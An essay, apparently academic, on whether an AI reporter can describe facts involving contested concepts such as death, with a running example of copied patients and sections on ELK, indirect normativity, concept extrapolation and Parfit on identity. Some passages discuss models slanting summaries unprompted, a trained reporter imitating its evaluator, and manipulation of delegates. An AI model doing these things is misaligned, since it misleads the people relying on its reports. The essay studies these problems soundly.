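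Models can slant a summary without being asked. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews. Another model then classified the tone of each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. About 22 per cent of the summaries differed in tone from their source. The models were small or old, and the researchers didn't test whether the changes affected readers.

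The wording of a question can change a model's advice even when the facts are the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. They described the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure, and asked seven models for advice. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32 per cent of comparisons, but went from yes to no in fewer than 1 per cent. Human raters, who didn't know which wording a model had seen, also judged that the answers to the failure versions presented more risk.

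Zhang and colleagues then gave three of the models both the chance of success and the chance of failure. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, which is about how often answers changed when the researchers repeated an identical question. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced the rate only to 23 per cent. A report on Plan A should therefore state both that 950 patients will live and that 50 will die.

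There is less evidence on human readers. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared students' choices when a safe option was described as lives saved or as lives lost. Choices differed by 19 points between the two wordings when students had opened at most one card of further information, but showed no clear difference when they had opened more. Fuller reports might therefore protect readers from slanted wording. But the students chose how much to read, and no topic appeared in both wordings, so this pattern could have other causes. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), wording changed people's initial support on two topics, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, but had no significant effect on how far they later changed their minds. Neither experiment tested a contested label such as "dead", which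 may affect readers more strongly than the wording of a risk.

The best reply to the problem of selection is a rule for choosing facts. The reporter could include a fact if changing it would change the verdict under at least one definition held by someone in the dispute. Under this rule, the report on Plan B would include the number of copies but not the colour of the scanner. Each side can add its own definition, and readers can ask for more detail on any point.

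Someone still has to choose which definitions to list. People may also care about facts that don't affect any definition of death, such as whether a company could switch the copies off when their families stop paying. The rule still requires a choice of values, but it makes that choice easier to see and correct, because an opponent can notice a missing definition much more easily than a missing fact among billions.

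### When the replacement words are contested too

The remedy assumes that people who drop a contested word have uncontested ones to use instead. Ideally, a reporter could translate everything into a single basic vocabulary. The best-known attempt to build one is Carnap's *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928). He tried to show how to define all the concepts of science, step by step, from a person's momentary experiences and a relation of remembered similarity between them. Quine objected that Carnap never showed how to get from experiences and logic to even the simple statement that some quality is at a certain place and time. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement.

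Language models haven't solved the problem by writing better definitions. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models defined 20 concepts, such as "expert" and "to accuse", then repeatedly looked for counterexamples and repaired the definitions. Over ten rounds, the definitions grew longer but showed no lasting improvement.

The difficulty affects even a short account of Plan B. On one common understanding, you can remember only what happened to you, so saying that the copies remember the patients' lives implies that the copies are the patients. The report above avoids the word "remember" by describing what the copies will say about the patient's childhood.

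That repair also suggests the best reply, which is that Chalmers's method of barring a contested word needs only words that both sides of the dispute at hand accept, not a vocabulary that works for every dispute. If the two sides start to argue about one of those words, the reporter can replace it with a more detailed description. This may fail when they reach a concept too basic to restate, as they might with consciousness. The reporter should then name that concept and explain that the two sides disagree about it.

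### Facts that human concepts do not cover

An AI may also know things that no human words describe. Christiano and colleagues imagine that tiny machines have filled Bob's brain. When Alice asks him to pick a number between 1 and 10, he picks 7 because the machines nudged one of his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that called this choice random, because nobody expects an explanation for it beyond chance. But if Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, she assumes that he learned the answer and remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that does this, a reporter that told her he learned it at school would be wrong.

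They therefore require the truth only where people already have an explanation that could turn out to be false. This leaves a gap in the report on Plan B, since the copies might differ from the patients in a way we have no concept for. The reporter can often describe the effects instead. It might warn that most copies will lose interest in their families within twenty years, for reasons humans can't understand. People can also learn new concepts, as they did when they began to explain flu by viruses instead of miasma.

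Neither reply helps if the difference has no effect that people would recognise but would matter to them if they understood it. Christiano and colleagues accept that their narrow elicitation would miss some subtle manipulation of this sort, and hope to guard against it by other means. The reporter could at least warn that parts of its forecast for Plan B have no human description, and patients could reasonably refuse for that reason.

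### When somebody needs a yes or no

A registrar must decide whether to issue death certificates for the patients in Plan B, and can't file a description instead. Legal words often leave such cases open. *Metis AI* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives the everyday example of "normal wear and tear", which a landlord and a tenant will interpret differently. Both can defend their reading, but somebody still has to decide who gets the deposit.

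The reporter can give a yes or no here if the law supplies the definition. If a statute defines death as the permanent end of the body's functions, the reporter can apply that definition and count 1,000 deaths. People who object then know that they disagree with the statute, and can try to change it.

Lawmakers also don't have to settle every use of the word at once. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how judges sometimes decide only the dispute before them, or postpone a decision until the wider debate has matured. A legislature could similarly decide who inherits a patient's house without deciding whether the patient survived.

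An answer can sometimes use a scale instead of a yes or no. People who agree about what an AI system can do still argue about whether it is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind scheme that grades systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks. It places frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". A scale gives readers more information, but somebody still has to choose a cut-off if a law applies only to AGI. Counting each copy as half a survivor would also require an arbitrary choice, because nothing in the forecast supports a half over a third.

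A planner can also look for a plan that does well under every definition. Suppose Plan C treats all thousand patients, and scans and copies only the 50 whom treatment fails to save. If survival requires bodily continuity, 50 patients die, the same number as under Plan A. If psychological continuity is enough, nobody dies, as under Plan B. Plan C is therefore at least as good as either of the other plans under both definitions.

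A planner needs both rows of the table to see why Plan C is better, and could easily miss this if it received only one verdict. If the reporter counted bodies, Plans A and C would tie at 50 deaths, and if it counted minds, Plans B and C would tie at none.

Plan C works only if the machine can still scan a dying brain. If the disease damages the brain too early for that, the planner must choose between Plans A and B, and describing the facts won't settle which is better. Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid such situations, because they think something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive. A planner that followed this principle would reject Plan B and treat the patients. People who regard copying as survival would object that it had let 50 patients die unnecessarily.

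## Whether a reporter can do its work without knowing our values

A reporter that only describes facts seems to need no opinion about what is good. ARC built its version of ELK on this hope. Christiano and colleagues list the complexity and incoherence of human values first among several well-known problems that their work doesn't tackle. The AI is supposed to supply the facts and leave the values to people. That works only if an AI can learn how people use words such as "alive" and "healthy" without also learning what they care about.

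### ARC's case for asking only narrow questions

Under narrow elicitation, people ask the reporter only questions that they already understand and that have a clear answer once the facts are known. "Is the diamond in the vault?" normally qualifies, but "Is this a good plan?" and questions that require a concept nobody has yet do not.

Christiano and colleagues set this limit because every training method they considered can fail even on clear questions, so there is little point yet in testing methods on unclear ones. They also claim, more boldly, that narrow answers may be enough to make powerful AI safe. Here people, like the diamond, are what the AI has to protect. If AI systems keep us alive and well, and leave us room to become wiser, we can put off the harder questions about what we want. They think "something has already gone wrong" once it is unclear whether people are alive because,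 they argue, in a future that is going well it is obvious whether people are alive, healthy and happy.

As with the swapped chair, the reporter's main task is then to explain why things look normal. The people in the forecast footage may look safe because they are safe, but the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people might be machines built to look human or actors trained to seem happy. A reporter can distinguish these cases without any view on how people ought to live.

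This is persuasive when the planner can choose a different plan, but less so when the unclear case has already arrived. A hospital may admit a patient whose body functions only with a ventilator, and an AI system that advises the doctors can't choose a plan in which the injury never happened. Something has indeed gone wrong, but the doctors still have to decide what to do next. Good plans can also lead to unclear cases. The ventilator saved many people who would otherwise have died, but left some others in a condition that earlier doctors never had to classify. A planner that rejected every plan with a possibly unclear result would have had a reason to reject the ventilator.

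### Passing hard questions to chosen delegates

For the questions that people put off, Christiano and colleagues sketch a plan called indirect normativity. It defines the AI's goal through a chain of people who each choose the next, so nobody has to write down what is good:

1. The owner considers various people who could take over the decision from her. Usually they are versions of herself tomorrow, in different possible futures. In one future she has eaten, and in another she has missed a meal. She asks the reporter what happened to each of them over the next 24 hours, and picks the one she would most like to decide for her.
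2. The AI predicts whom that person would pick next, after asking the same sort of questions.
3. The AI repeats this many times, which should lead to wiser and wiser delegates.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Nobody in this process asks the reporter what is good. For example, we may not yet have the concepts to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally, but a later delegate might. The AI has to keep people safe and acquire enough resources and influence to act on their conclusions later, but it doesn't have to predict those conclusions.

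The plan assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy, that they don't mind an AI that mostly waits, and that each delegate is sensible enough to choose the next. Small mistakes at each step could still add up to a bad result. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

An AI or a human opponent could exploit the chain, though. Suppose the owner watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, she decides to devote her life to making them. Nothing that happened to her on any one day looks wrong, so narrow questions won't reveal the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her with the versions of herself who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of them think a world full of paperclips would be bad, so the AI should give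 little weight to the one who disagrees.

They also describe a case where this remedy fails. Breathing slightly different air might slowly drive people mad. If most possible atmospheres had this effect, the sane version of the owner would be the unusual one. They therefore suggest having the AI prefer conditions close to those humans are adapted to. This preference is sensible, but somebody must build it in before the first delegate has chosen anything.

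Delegation also doesn't remove the question about copying. A patient could name her future copy as her delegate without believing that the copy is her, because she may choose anyone she trusts. But the AI is supposed to keep her safe in the meantime, and people disagree about whether the scanner would leave her safe.

### Miles's objection

The AI safety educator Robert Miles doubts that people can teach an AI their concepts separately from their values. *Robert Miles's Shortform* (2022) describes training data for ELK that would include questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but deliberately leave out questions about values, such as "Should we go ahead with this plan?" An AI might learn from these data exactly how people use their concepts now. But people revise their concepts when they meet a sufficiently strange situation, and how they revise them depends on their values.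 Miles therefore concludes that no such dataset can teach an AI to extend human concepts far beyond the cases in the data.

He credited conversations with Alex Flint, who was preparing a post that would move towards proving related claims. Flint and his co-authors presented the argument in a LessWrong post on automated ontology identification. They illustrated it with a paragliding event where the organisers separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a locally valid licence. Everyone knew these facts and still had to decide which group to put the pilot in. The visitor belonged with the licensed pilots if the distinction was meant to prevent crashes, but not if it was meant to satisfy the law.

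Suppose every earlier pilot had either both a licence and experience or neither. A complete record of how the organisers classified them would fit both rules, so it would not show which one to apply to the visitor.

Miles is right about cases like this, but people can often apply a concept to new situations without consulting their values. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that we don't define what we value in terms of the smallest parts of the world, so our values can stay the same when our theory of physics changes. Someone who learns quantum mechanics still knows whether there is a chair to sit on. People need to consult their values when a new situation separates things that used to go together and they care about more than one of them.

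*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that asking people again whenever conditions change may not help if their answers come in the old vocabulary. For example, "consent" can mean that a person explicitly approved of something, or that they made a choice free from manipulation. An AI that can influence what people approve of may obtain their approval without giving them a free choice. If people are still asked only whether they consented, more answers won't reveal the difference. The questions could cover approval and manipulation separately, but somebody first has to notice that the two meanings no longer coincide.

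### The iteration argument

To look for a proof, Flint and his co-authors supposed that somebody had solved the translation problem and worked out what would follow. They use three definitions:

- The **easy set** contains cases that people can answer perfectly and can recognise as easy. For the SmartVault, it might contain every plan that uses only one moving part.
- A **conservative** reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no. It may answer no when the true answer is yes.
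- A **helpful** reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

A reporter that always answers no is conservative, because it never gives a false yes, but it isn't helpful. An "automated ontology identifier" is a method that takes a predictor and people's answers in the easy set, and always finds a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. To keep the task fair, the method may assume that such a reporter can be read off simply from the predictor's calculations. For example, the activity of two particular neurons might be enough to show that the diamond is still there.

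Suppose there are 100 possible plans, and 60 of them keep the diamond in the vault. People can judge ten of the plans and correctly answer yes to six. The method then finds a reporter that answers yes to two more plans. A conservative reporter is never wrong when it answers yes, so both plans must be safe.

Next, developers combine the new reporter with the human answers, so that the combined reporter answers yes whenever either of them does. Neither ever gives a false yes, so the combined reporter doesn't either. It now correctly answers yes to eight plans. Developers can add the two new plans to the training data as though people had labelled them. They then train another predictor, perhaps on sound instead of video, and apply the method again. Each time, the method has to find at least one more safe plan. Since 54 of the safe plans were outside the original easy set, the combined reporter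 will correctly answer yes to all 60 after at most 54 rounds, and no to the other 40.

A fixed point is a result that another round would leave unchanged. If developers can find a suitable predictor whenever cases remain, the only fixed point is a reporter that is right about everything.

Flint and his co-authors did not show that the process always reaches this point when the number of cases is unlimited. One commenter gave the counterexample of a reporter that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. In each round, the reporter could learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, so it would keep improving forever without becoming able to handle any harder essays. Flint's team agreed that they might have to require progress on some share of the remaining cases.

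The puzzle appears when the cases include situations so strange that people would have to revise their concept of a diamond or a vault. The final reporter would answer questions about these situations too. But according to Flint and his co-authors, the right revision depends on what people value, and the process began with a limited number of answers to questions that had nothing to do with values. They could find no plausible source for the reporter's information about values, so they suspect that no such method can exist.

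They found no formal impossibility result, and said that either part of the argument might be mistaken. Even a successful proof would rule out only an automatic method that comes with a safety guarantee. People could still study an AI piece by piece until they understood its concepts, and ordinary machine learning, which offers no guarantee, would be unaffected.

### Replies to the argument

Several commenters objected that iteration can't create information, so any information in the last reporter must have been implicit in the original data or in the assumptions. Flint's side accepted this and replied that the rounds might be a slow way of working out what the data already imply. How much a narrow set of answers can imply about unfamiliar cases remains an open question.

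One commenter thought it would be simpler to leave out iteration. Two settings could agree on every answer in the easy set but have different right answers in some harder case. A reporter that must never give a false yes has to answer no in that case, because its data don't show which setting it is in. Flint's side objected that this would also prove that a program can't learn to tell cats from dogs. But we let such a program make mistakes, whereas the reporter in their argument may never give a false yes.

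The copied patients illustrate this simpler argument well. Two towns could agree about every patient who has ever lived, and so have identical records, even though only one would count a copy as a survivor. A conservative reporter trained on these records would have to answer no when asked whether a copied patient had survived. People in the first town would consider this an error, though the rules permit it. This supports Miles without relying on the fixed point.

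The demand for a perfect guarantee is unrealistic. Another commenter imagined a vault with 20 two-position switches, and so about a million possible plans. If half of them are safe, each round adds one plan, and each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going wrong, the chance of classifying every safe plan correctly is less than one in 10²²². Flint's side suggested accepting a yes only when several reporters, trained on different kinds of sensor data, agree. This reduces errors a great deal if the reporters' errors are independent, but all the sensors observe the same world and may be wrong for the same reason.

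A further objection is that the set of cases widens during the argument without acknowledgement. It starts with only cases where the question has a definite answer. If somebody grinds the diamond to dust, "Is the diamond in the vault?" may no longer have one, so that case is excluded. By the end, however, the reporter is expected to handle cases where the owner's words no longer fit the situation and she really wants to know whether she can still spend the diamond.

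This objection succeeds against the argument as it stands. If the argument excludes the unclear cases, the final reporter has learned many facts but hasn't extended any concept, so no information about values is missing. If the argument includes them, it was never plausible that developers could always find a suitable predictor. Miles can accept this, because his claim was about the unclear cases from the beginning.

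The remaining reply is that the true list of answers can leave some questions undecided. If a plan takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the planner then looks for a plan that gets a clear yes. The commenter who proposed this points out that we can make sure nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding, for every possible arrangement of molecules, whether it is a person. This is close to ARC's own view.

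Developers could design the training to leave such blanks. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better. Borderline cases would then have no effect on training. However, a reporter that nobody has corrected on these cases may still answer them with a firm yes.

Language models already have a similar problem, since they rarely ask what an ambiguous question means. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that they are even less likely to ask when given background documents. The paper recommends rewarding models for saying that a question is unclear. This should help with ambiguities that people already recognise, since people can label only those.

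### What the 2026 theorem assumes

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem about whether an AI reports its own beliefs. The theorem concerns a different difficulty from the proof that Flint and his co-authors wanted, though the two might look alike. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. Suppose an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero. If the other measurements make wind more likely than not, the honest answer is that it is windy.

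Friedl and colleagues first show that, in suitable environments, honest answers from a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI are also true. This seems to be a reason to reward true answers in the hope of getting honest ones. The theorem shows that such training can still produce an AI that imitates the evaluator, though not that it must.

The proof assumes that the AI and its developers share the same variables, so it sets ontology mismatch aside, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge. They also ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's picture of the world. The theorem therefore neither proves nor refutes Miles's claim. The two difficulties also need different remedies. Researchers who could examine an AI's internal calculations might be able to tell an honest system from an imitator, but the honest system would still need to know whether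 to count a copy as a living patient.

### Knowing when to stop

To answer "ambiguous" at the right moments, a reporter has to recognise when a concept no longer fits. Flint and his co-authors think recognising this already requires knowing our values.

In their example, a robot surgeon has a plan that would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work perfectly. But the molecules of living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the reversed dog would starve on any food that now exists on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this would find nothing wrong even in an autopsy. If the owner asks only whether the dog will be healthy, we wouldn't want the reporter to simply answer yes.

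Nobody minds if someone reverses a diamond in the same way, or if the surgeon moves the dog across the room or turns it round. So the reporter can't rely on a general rule about which physical changes go too far, because it has to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds. Programmers could forbid mirror images, but they would soon need another rule for the next surprise. They could also forbid every very sophisticated plan, but careful developers might then lose out to less careful ones.

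The example is a good argument against any rule based on how strange a change is. It is less convincing as a case where only values could help, because the dog's starvation is a plain fact that the predictor can forecast. A reporter would avoid the disaster if it knew that people who ask about a dog's health expect a healthy dog to go on living. This is modest knowledge about what people care about, and it probably shows in how they talk about their dogs.

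A commenter suggested that a reporter could watch for cases where features that had always occurred together no longer do. If every pilot so far had both a licence and experience or had neither, a pilot with only one is a warning sign. The reporter could refuse to classify that pilot even if it didn't know which feature the organisers cared about. But it would have to know which features to watch. If the unlicensed pilots in the data all happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, an unlicensed pilot with another name would also break a pattern.

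A reporter that stopped for every new feature would never answer anything, because some pattern breaks every day. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan gives the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing. It is nearly always longer than it has ever been, so nearly every day is new in that respect. Armstrong replies that people can easily tell that the blockchain's length has no bearing on what they value, and admits that this is a human judgement.

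ELK's central cases are also far from this limit. As another commenter pointed out, in many situations it is completely clear what it means for the diamond to be in the vault, but people can't follow the events well enough to know whether it is. A reporter could be very useful in those cases and stop early everywhere else. It would need some information about what people care about to tell which surprises to mention, but much less than it would need to rank whole plans.

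### Extending a concept deliberately

Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining the company Aligned AI, doesn't try to keep values out. He thinks that extending human concepts to new situations is the centre of the alignment problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when features that used to occur together no longer do, so that a concept based on them no longer fits. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The paper gives the example of a police AI that has learned the old definition of death, that the heart has stopped, and would therefore arrest heart transplant surgeons.

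Sometimes an old concept has only one real successor. Armstrong told AXRP that this was more or less true of mass when physicists moved from Newton's theory to relativity. But temperature has at least two: the quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. When a concept has several successors, keeping "as much of its meaning as possible" doesn't determine which one to choose, because each may preserve a different part.

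Machine learning systems often settle on one extension without anyone noticing. Franklin and colleagues describe a program that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in medical images but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. It was therefore useless for finding patients who still needed treatment.

Armstrong's team wants a system to produce several candidates instead. In one of their tests, the training images show smiling people with "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with "sad". Later images mix the expressions and words, and the system should detect that its labels could have referred to either the faces or the words.

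Even a simple image can be divided into features in a huge number of ways. Suppose every training image shows either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a program could also use each curve of each digit as a feature. Unlabelled images help narrow down the options. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, the two digits can evidently differ, and the system should treat them as separate candidate features. So facts about the world can supply some of the possible extensions of a concept, even if they can't show which one people would want.

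Developers can choose among the candidates by asking people, but Armstrong regards this as a stopgap for present systems. An AI could also act conservatively and look for a result that does reasonably well under every candidate. He thinks this often works because the more people have of most things, the less they value getting more. Few people could say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most of the answers they might give lead to a world with both art and living people. For the thousand patients, this approach would favour Plan C, which treats everyone and copies only those who would die anyway.

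Armstrong concedes that the method doesn't really work when the candidates are directly opposed. The two definitions of survival are opposed if Plan C is impossible. A cautious AI might then choose Plan A, because its worst result is much less bad than Plan B's. But that would treat the two definitions as deserving equal attention and give priority to avoiding the worst result. People who are sure that copying is survival would reject both steps, and the forecast doesn't show that they are wrong.

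Values also enter through the people who write the program. Armstrong's example is a filter for clickbait, which attracts people's attention in a way that isn't good for them. A programmer who sets the filter to treat list articles as likely clickbait is judging what is good for readers, but may think the choice is purely technical. Armstrong expects some of the rules for extending concepts to contain such judgements, and sees nothing wrong with adding them deliberately if they work. Developers could also put some of these choices to the public.

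He told AXRP that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. One of his favourite examples of it succeeding is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The suffragettes demanded far more than the writers of that sentence intended, and people got from one to the other by arguing about what equality was for. A reporter trained only on how the writers used the word "men" would probably have answered that the sentence gave women no claim to a vote.

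## Copying and uploading: what is left to ask once the facts are in

Much of the modern argument about copied people comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He thought that someone who knew everything that would happen to their body and mind could still ask "Will that person be me?", but the question would only be about words. If he is right, people who disagree about whether a scanned and copied patient has survived should instead ask which parts of ordinary survival they care about.

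### The teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that people travel to Mars by machine. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button, and he still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this is merely a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller has died and a replica has taken his place.

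In the "Branch-Line Case", a newer scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart. He walks out of the cubicle on Earth, learns that he will probably die within a few days, and talks to his replica on a screen. The replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. The two men seem to be different people, because if one pinches himself the other feels nothing. Parfit nevertheless thinks that the dying man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though he admits in *A Response* that he would find this hard to believe in the man's place.

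Parfit defends such stories against Quine, who distrusted them, by arguing that they reveal what we believe about ourselves. Most people who hear them feel sure that the man on Mars either is or is not the traveller, even if they can't say which.

### Relation R

The question is whether two people are one and the same, which is different from whether they are alike. Two new billiard balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a white ball that somebody paints red is still the same ball. Parfit compares two accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. On the physical criterion, enough of the person's brain must go on existing as the brain of a living person. The psychological criterion relies on mental links, which he divides into two relations:

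- **Psychological connectedness** consists of direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief. It comes in degrees, and is strong if there are at least half as many links over a day as in the life of nearly every actual person.
- **Psychological continuity** consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

A woman of fifty may have few direct links with herself at twenty. But she has strong links with herself yesterday, as she did then with herself the day before, and the chain continues back to when she was twenty. Parfit uses "Relation R" for connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause.

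That condition matters for the replica on Mars. Memories normally last because a brain lasts, and the traveller's brain is gone. Parfit argues that any cause will do. He imagines artificial eyes that give a blind person the same visual experiences as natural ones, reliably caused by whatever is in front of her. He thinks this would be just as good as seeing, even though we might refuse to call it that.

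Bishop Butler, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, objected that memory can't explain identity, because we count something as a memory only if it happened to the person who remembers it. Parfit answers with "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's. Suppose surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been, and Paul confirms that he saw it. Jane can conclude that she has a quasi-memory of his experience. A reporter describing the copies can likewise say "quasi-remember" instead of "remember".

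Parfit's wider view, called reductionism, is that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of related mental and physical events. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he gives the example of several trees growing together on a hill. If you already know about the trees and then learn that they make up a copse, you have learned something about the word "copse" but nothing more about the hill.

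### Questions with no answer

Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club? A rule about restarting the club could have settled this, but suppose there was none. Then "same club" and "new club that is exactly similar" describe the same events, and someone who knows who met, when, and under what rules knows everything there is to know. Parfit calls such a question empty, and any answer we give it is one we decide on rather than discover.

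Parfit thinks the same can be true of people. In the "Physical Spectrum", surgeons replace some of a patient's cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replace none, the patient clearly survives. If they replace all of them, the result is teletransportation, which many people regard as death. He asks what happens at 30, 50 or 70 per cent. If there is always an answer to whether the patient survives, then at some point replacing a few more cells must make the difference between the patient and a new person. No experiment could find that point, because everyone who woke up would be inclined to believe that they were the patient.

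Someone may reply that the patient survives even if all the cells are replaced. Parfit answers with the "Combined Spectrum", in which the new cells also become less like the old ones from case to case. At the far end, the surgeons have built a replica of the film star Greta Garbo, and nobody thinks she is the patient.

In *Parfit on what matters in survival*, Brueckner (1993) examined the role of indeterminacy in this reasoning. He objected, among other things, that Parfit had replaced one incredible line with two, since there would have to be a last case in which the patient definitely survives, and later a last case in which the question of survival has no answer. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) admitted that he couldn't solve this problem, but denied that it showed that every case has an answer. That seems fair, since the same puzzle affects "bald" and "tall", and few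 people conclude that there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall.

A court might still need an answer. Parfit suggests that the law could count a patient as surviving if surgeons replaced less than half of the body, just as it could count an audio system as the same one if the new parts cost less than half the original price. He calls such rulings "mere decisions".

He doesn't treat every hard question this way. If a strange creature wriggles after an injury, he finds it incredible that "Is it in pain?" could be a question about words. So on his view, there is a right answer to whether a copied patient feels anything, even if there is none to whether she is the original patient.

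### One patient, two survivors

The spectrum suggests that identity is sometimes indeterminate. Parfit also makes the more radical claim that identity never matters in itself. His best-known argument for this, which Parfit (1971) set out in *Personal Identity*, uses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a brain and put each half into a new body. People have survived the loss of half their brain, and we are to suppose that either half of this patient's brain could support a full mental life. The argument runs roughly as follows:

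1. If surgeons transplant one half and destroy the other, the person who wakes up is the patient, who has kept everything that matters in survival.
2. If they transplant both halves, the patient's relation to each of the two people who wake up is in itself the same as in the single transplant.
3. This relation can't lose what matters merely because the patient also has it to somebody else.
4. So the patient's relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters.
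5. It is not true that the patient is identical to each of them. One person can't be two people, and nothing could make the patient one of them rather than the other.
6. So identity is not what matters in survival.

In support of the third step, Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Division doubles a patient's remaining years, although the years happen to run side by side. A patient who feared division as much as death would be like a man who refused a drug that doubled his remaining years because he thought it would kill him.

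One could resist the fifth step by saying that the patient becomes one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't think a divided mind is absurd. He imagines a student who can disconnect the halves of his brain at will, tries two solutions to an exam problem at once, and then reunites his mind to write out the better one. But after a permanent division, the two people could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so it would be very odd to count them as one person.

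Brueckner thought that Parfit relied on indeterminacy to show that identity doesn't matter, and that Parfit then undermined this premise by allowing that the patient is neither of the two people. Parfit replied that the argument doesn't need indeterminacy. It needs only the claim that the relation isn't truly identity, which holds whether there is no answer to who the patient is or the answer is "neither".

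Indeterminacy alone wouldn't show that identity is unimportant. Identity could matter enormously even if questions about it sometimes have no answer, and a patient facing the scanner could then have a grave question that nobody can settle. The patient could drop the question only by accepting that identity doesn't matter.

The philosopher Mark Johnston accepts that division preserves what matters, but thinks Parfit's conclusion follows only if the patient is definitely neither of the resulting people. Parfit finds this implausible. He asks why it wouldn't matter that the patient was no longer definitely alive if it would matter greatly that the patient was definitely dead. Johnston could still reply that identity matters in ordinary cases and that we sensibly extend the same concern to a case where the question of identity has no answer.

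Brueckner also objected that Parfit had assumed Relation R is what matters. Parfit replied that his argument assumes only that each of the two people has whatever matters. Each of them has half of the patient's brain, so even someone who thinks only the brain matters could accept the argument. The argument therefore doesn't show that copying is as good as survival, since a copy has none of the patient's brain.

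### An argument that needs no division

Another of Parfit's arguments does bear on copying. Suppose every cell in a patient's brain has a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace the cells with healthy duplicates. They could do this in a hundred operations, replacing a hundredth of the brain each time, or they could remove the whole brain before inserting any duplicates. On a view that requires the same brain to continue, the patient survives the hundred operations, like the ship of Theseus, but dies if the surgeons remove the whole brain first.

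Both methods leave the same new cells in the same places. They differ only in the order of removing and inserting, which Parfit thinks can't matter in itself. In his "Argument from Below", he claims that if identity just consists in such facts, it can't matter more than they do.

Johnston replies that a whole may matter even if the facts that make it up do not. He adds that if everything consists of particles, Parfit's reasoning would show that nothing matters, because no fact about a particle matters in itself. Parfit answers that identity depends on the facts that make it up more closely than pain depends on facts about particles. If you know what happens to a patient's brain and memories, and understand the word "person", you can work out everything there is to know about identity, but knowing where the particles are and what "pain" means would not tell you who is in pain.

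This deals with the particles but not with Johnston's main point. A man may be devoted to his childhood home without caring about particular bricks or the order in which the builders laid them. Parfit would say that someone who cares about identity in this way cares more about language than about reality. The patient might say that she cares about continuing to exist, not about the word "person". Parfit and the patient agree on what the surgeons will do but disagree about what deserves concern, so a reporter shouldn't present "identity doesn't matter" as one of the underlying facts.

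### How many patients were there to begin with?

Noonan (2024), in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, develops an objection by Eric Olson. Olson argues that Parfit relies on a very permissive view of what exists and does not defend it. On this view, every region of space and time that is full of matter contains a thing that fits it exactly. If so, there were already two people present before the surgeons divided the patient's brain. They shared a body until the operation and had separate bodies afterwards. Each person who wakes up is identical to someone who was there before, so the case does not separate identity from what matters.

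Olson's objection does not rule out the weaker conclusion that a patient needs only the survival of someone who now shares his body. But that conclusion still makes survival depend on identity, and Parfit wanted to show that it doesn't.

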